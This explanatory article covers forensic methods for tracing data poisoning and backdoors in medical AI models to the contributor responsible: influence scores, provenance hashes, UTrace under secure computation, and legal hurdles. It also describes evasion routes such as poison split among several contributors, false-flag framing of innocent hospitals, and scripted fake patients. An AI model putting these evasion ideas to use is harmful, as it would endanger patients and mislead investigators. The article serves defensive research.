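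Researchers tested four standard influence estimators on a deliberately easy case. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane" to 10,000 photographs. Networks trained without the zeros misclassified handwritten zeros about half the time, while networks trained with them always answered "aeroplane", so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. Yet none of the estimators consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential examples.

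Their correction divides each training gradient by its own length, so that only its direction counts:

$$\tilde I(z_i,z)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\frac{\nabla L(z_i)}{\lVert\nabla L(z_i)\rVert}$$

Suppose the gradient of the failed X-ray is (0.6, 0.8), ignoring H and n. A poisoned image that the model fits well has the gradient (0.006, 0.008), and a difficult clean image has the gradient (1, 0). The original formula gives the poisoned image a score of 0.01 and the clean one 0.6. After the correction, the poisoned image scores 1 and the clean one still scores 0.6.

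The version that worked best drops H and adds up the similarity in direction at several points during training. This helps because the poison's effect is easier to see before the model has fully learned it. When Hammoudeh and Lowd hid 50 poisoned sentences among 67,349 from film reviews, this version ranked the poisoned ones almost perfectly. It did as well on a backdoor in recordings of spoken digits.

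Influence scores can also help an investigator decide which failure to trace. A hospital may know of 200 missed pneumonias and suspect that an attacker caused one of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the target of an attack to have an unusual number of very influential training examples. For each case, they subtract the median influence score from every training example's score and divide by a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect. They then rank the cases by a high result, such as the tenth-highest. If that result is 3 for most of the missed pneumonias and 12 for one, the hospital should trace that one first.

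A patient with a rare disease could produce the same pattern without any poisoning. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that neural networks can learn rare cases from one or two examples, so a handful of similar patients may dominate the prediction. Using the tenth-highest score prevents this false alarm for a disease with three training examples, but not for one with 30.

### Linking the examples to a contributor

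Once the investigator has a list of suspect examples, provenance records should show who supplied them. Suppose the company's 10,000 X-rays came from three hospitals. Hospital C sent 3,000, but it had bought 1,000 of these from an outside vendor. Poison Forensics flags 96 images:

| Source | Images supplied | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital A | 4,000 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Hospital B | 3,000 | 1 | 0.03% |
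| Hospital C, own patients | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Hospital C, bought from the vendor | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% |

If the records show only which hospital uploaded each file, 93 of the 96 flagged images trace back to Hospital C. The vendor can be identified only if Hospital C recorded the purchase and passed that record on with the images. The records should also track labels separately from images, because the vendor may have supplied good images that somebody else mislabelled.

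A useful record includes a *cryptographic hash* of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the vendor's delivery note lists the hashes and they match the files in the training set, nobody altered the images after delivery. If they don't match, someone at Hospital C or the company may have altered the images, or a routine conversion may have changed the files. Shan and colleagues warn that nobody can assign responsibility unless the records are accurate and hard to tamper with, and they regard this as an open problem.

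The company can check the result by testing one source at a time. Baracaldo and colleagues proposed such a method in 2017, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. It groups the training data by source, trains a model with and without each group, and rejects a group if the model does better on trusted data without it. A backdoor hardly affects accuracy on trusted data, so the company should instead test each retrained model on the failed X-ray. If the model detects the pneumonia only when the vendor's images are left out, that is strong evidence against those images. The test takes four training runs, compared with 10,000 for testing every image separately.

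Testing sources one at a time fails when several carry the same poison. Suppose the vendor had also sold images to Hospital B. Removing either hospital's data would leave the other's poison in place, so the failure would persist and both hospitals would look innocent. If the company had good records of which images came from the vendor, it could remove them all at once. But if contributors were secretly working together, the company wouldn't know whose data to remove together.

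### Tracing when nobody may see the records

Some joint projects never let anyone see the pooled data. Each hospital splits its numbers into random-looking parts and gives one part to each of several servers. A temperature of 38.5 might be split into 61.2 and −22.7. Using a technique called *secure multi-party computation*, the servers then train the model together on these parts, without any server having access to a patient's actual temperature.

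Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for such projects. During training, the servers store a compressed gradient for every record at several points, also split into parts. After a failure, they compare each stored gradient with the gradient of the failed case, using the same similarity in direction as Hammoudeh and Lowd's best version. Each hospital's score is the average of its k most similar records:

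$$s_h=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in T_h} I_i$$

Here $I_i$ is the similarity score of record i, and $T_h$ contains the k highest-scoring records from hospital h. Suppose a dishonest hospital has 1,000 records, of which ten are poisoned and score 0.9, while the others score 0.10. Its average is 0.108, so an honest hospital whose records all score 0.12 would look worse. With k = 10, the dishonest hospital scores 0.9 and the honest one 0.12.

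The investigator learns only how the hospitals rank and which ones exceed a cutoff. Individual records stay hidden, and tracing still works if a hospital deletes its data after training. If the servers combined their parts of the stored gradients, however, the gradients could sometimes reveal the records used to compute them.

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with ten contributors, of whom one to four were dishonest, and compared it with unlearning each contributor's data in turn. The figures below, for CIFAR-10, are the share of dishonest contributors that each method identified:

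| Attack | Dishonest contributors | Unlearning | UTrace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 1 | 100% | 99.8% |
| BadNets | 4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Flipped labels in one subpopulation | 1 | 92.1% | 72.2% |
| Flipped labels in one subpopulation | 4 | 1.6% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew | 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Witches' Brew | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 1 | 79.4% | 35.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4 | 9.4% | 0.2% |

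Both methods were worse at tracing the subpopulation attack when the poison was divided among four contributors, though UTrace still did better than unlearning. Of the four attacks, this one is the closest to poisoning a model against one group of patients. The last two attacks use clean-label poison, and both methods were almost useless at this cutoff when the poison came from four contributors. For Witches' Brew, the ranking was more informative than the cutoff, because UTrace always ranked a dishonest contributor first.

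Some contributor comes first in every ranking, even when everyone is honest. Rose and colleagues therefore set the cutoff so that each honest contributor would exceed it in about 0.1% of ordinary errors. At that rate, a project with 50 honest hospitals that traced 1,000 ordinary errors could expect about 50 false accusations. There could be more in practice, because the ten contributors in the experiment had nearly the same mix of classes, and real hospitals may differ more.

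Preparing the CIFAR-10 gradients for tracing took at least 374 hours on a fast local network, although each trace then took less than a minute under the weakest security assumptions. Rose and colleagues used no medical data.

### Whether the contributor is responsible

Provenance records identify the account or organisation that a file came from, which may not be who tampered with it. In the example, the vendor may have bought the 92 images from someone else, or a criminal may have used a vendor employee's password. At a hospital, malware could alter files under a technician's name. Unlike the training data, access logs and the scanner's original files can help here.

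Abtahi and colleagues' scenario of recruited fake patients is the hardest case, because every record is accurate. A recruit describes unusual heart symptoms, adds that it is "probably just stress", and mentions that they started after a change of diet. The doctor signs the AI scribe's note in good faith. These visits make up less than 0.1% of the health system's data, but in the scenario that is enough to bias the models trained on it. A perfect trace would lead to real appointments with honest doctors at many clinics. The recruits and whoever paid them are responsible, but no provenance record identifies the person who paid.

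Investigators could look for the script by checking whether groups of notes are less varied in wording than expected, as Abtahi and colleagues suggest. If 300 recruits and 50 of 100,000 genuine patients with heart complaints used the phrase about diet, about 86% of the matching notes would be fake. That would be good evidence of a campaign but poor evidence against any one patient, because 50 of the people who used the phrase would have real symptoms. Evidence of payment or shared contact details would be much stronger.

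An attacker might also design a failure so that the trace leads to an innocent supplier, which Shan and colleagues call a "false flag". For example, the attacker could alter an X-ray until its gradient resembled those of Hospital A's images and then report the model's mistake. Shan and colleagues think this would be harder than an ordinary attack and would require access to the training data, but they did not test it. Rose and colleagues assume that the people who report failures are honest. Shan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm any finding before anyone acts on it. That person should also ask who reported the failure and who would benefit from the accusation.

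### Auditing across hospitals under privacy law

Finding the fake patients requires comparing notes from many people, probably at several hospitals. According to Abtahi and colleagues, investigators may need evidence of an attack to legally justify the comparison, but they can get that evidence only by making the comparison. The attack also doesn't look like ordinary fraud, since the visits took place and the bills are correct.

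Abtahi and colleagues, who say they are not giving legal advice, read the American HIPAA rules as letting a hospital use patient records for its own operations. Research use may require approval from an ethics board, removal of identifying details or a data-use agreement. They say most hospitals still avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for anomalies because they fear breaking the rules. HIPAA also lets hospitals share a *limited data set* with each other under an agreement about its use. This omits names and record numbers but can keep the dates of visits, which would help to reveal a poisoning campaign.

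Europe's GDPR gives health data special protection. Abtahi and colleagues think its provisions on legitimate interests and on public interest in public health could support a search for poisoned data. The second provision needs a basis in EU or national law, so a hospital can't rely on it merely because the search seems useful. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Leaving a note out of a training set probably doesn't affect the patient significantly, but refusing someone an appointment because software flags a suspected script could well do so. Anti-discrimination law would also be a concern if the suspected group shared an ethnicity or a disability.

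Abtahi and colleagues conclude that these are practical hurdles rather than absolute barriers. Hospitals could reduce them by each running the same search on their own notes and sharing only the number of matches per month. If five hospitals saw a phrase become common in the same spring, they would have reason to investigate further, without any patient's record having left its hospital. In the vendor example, the company could learn even more from purchase records, which contain no patient data.

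### What the EU AI Act requires

Abtahi and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act lacks specific requirements for testing medical devices against attacks. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular test, but Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that poison the training data or components that somebody else trained. Article 10 requires developers to manage how they collect data and where it comes from. Together, these requirements are a reason to keep provenance records, though neither article specifies how detailed the records must be or requires developers to trace every failure.

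The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The later date is for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt detailed rules for the European Health Data Space, which will make health records from the 27 member states available for research and development. Those rules could specify what provenance information must accompany the records.

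In the meantime, developers can put the requirement into their contracts. A contract with Hospital C could require it to name the original source of every image, supply the file hashes and keep its access logs for several years. Abtahi and colleagues expect some attacks to go unnoticed for more than a year. If the hospital deleted its logs after six months, it would have no record of who had used the account.
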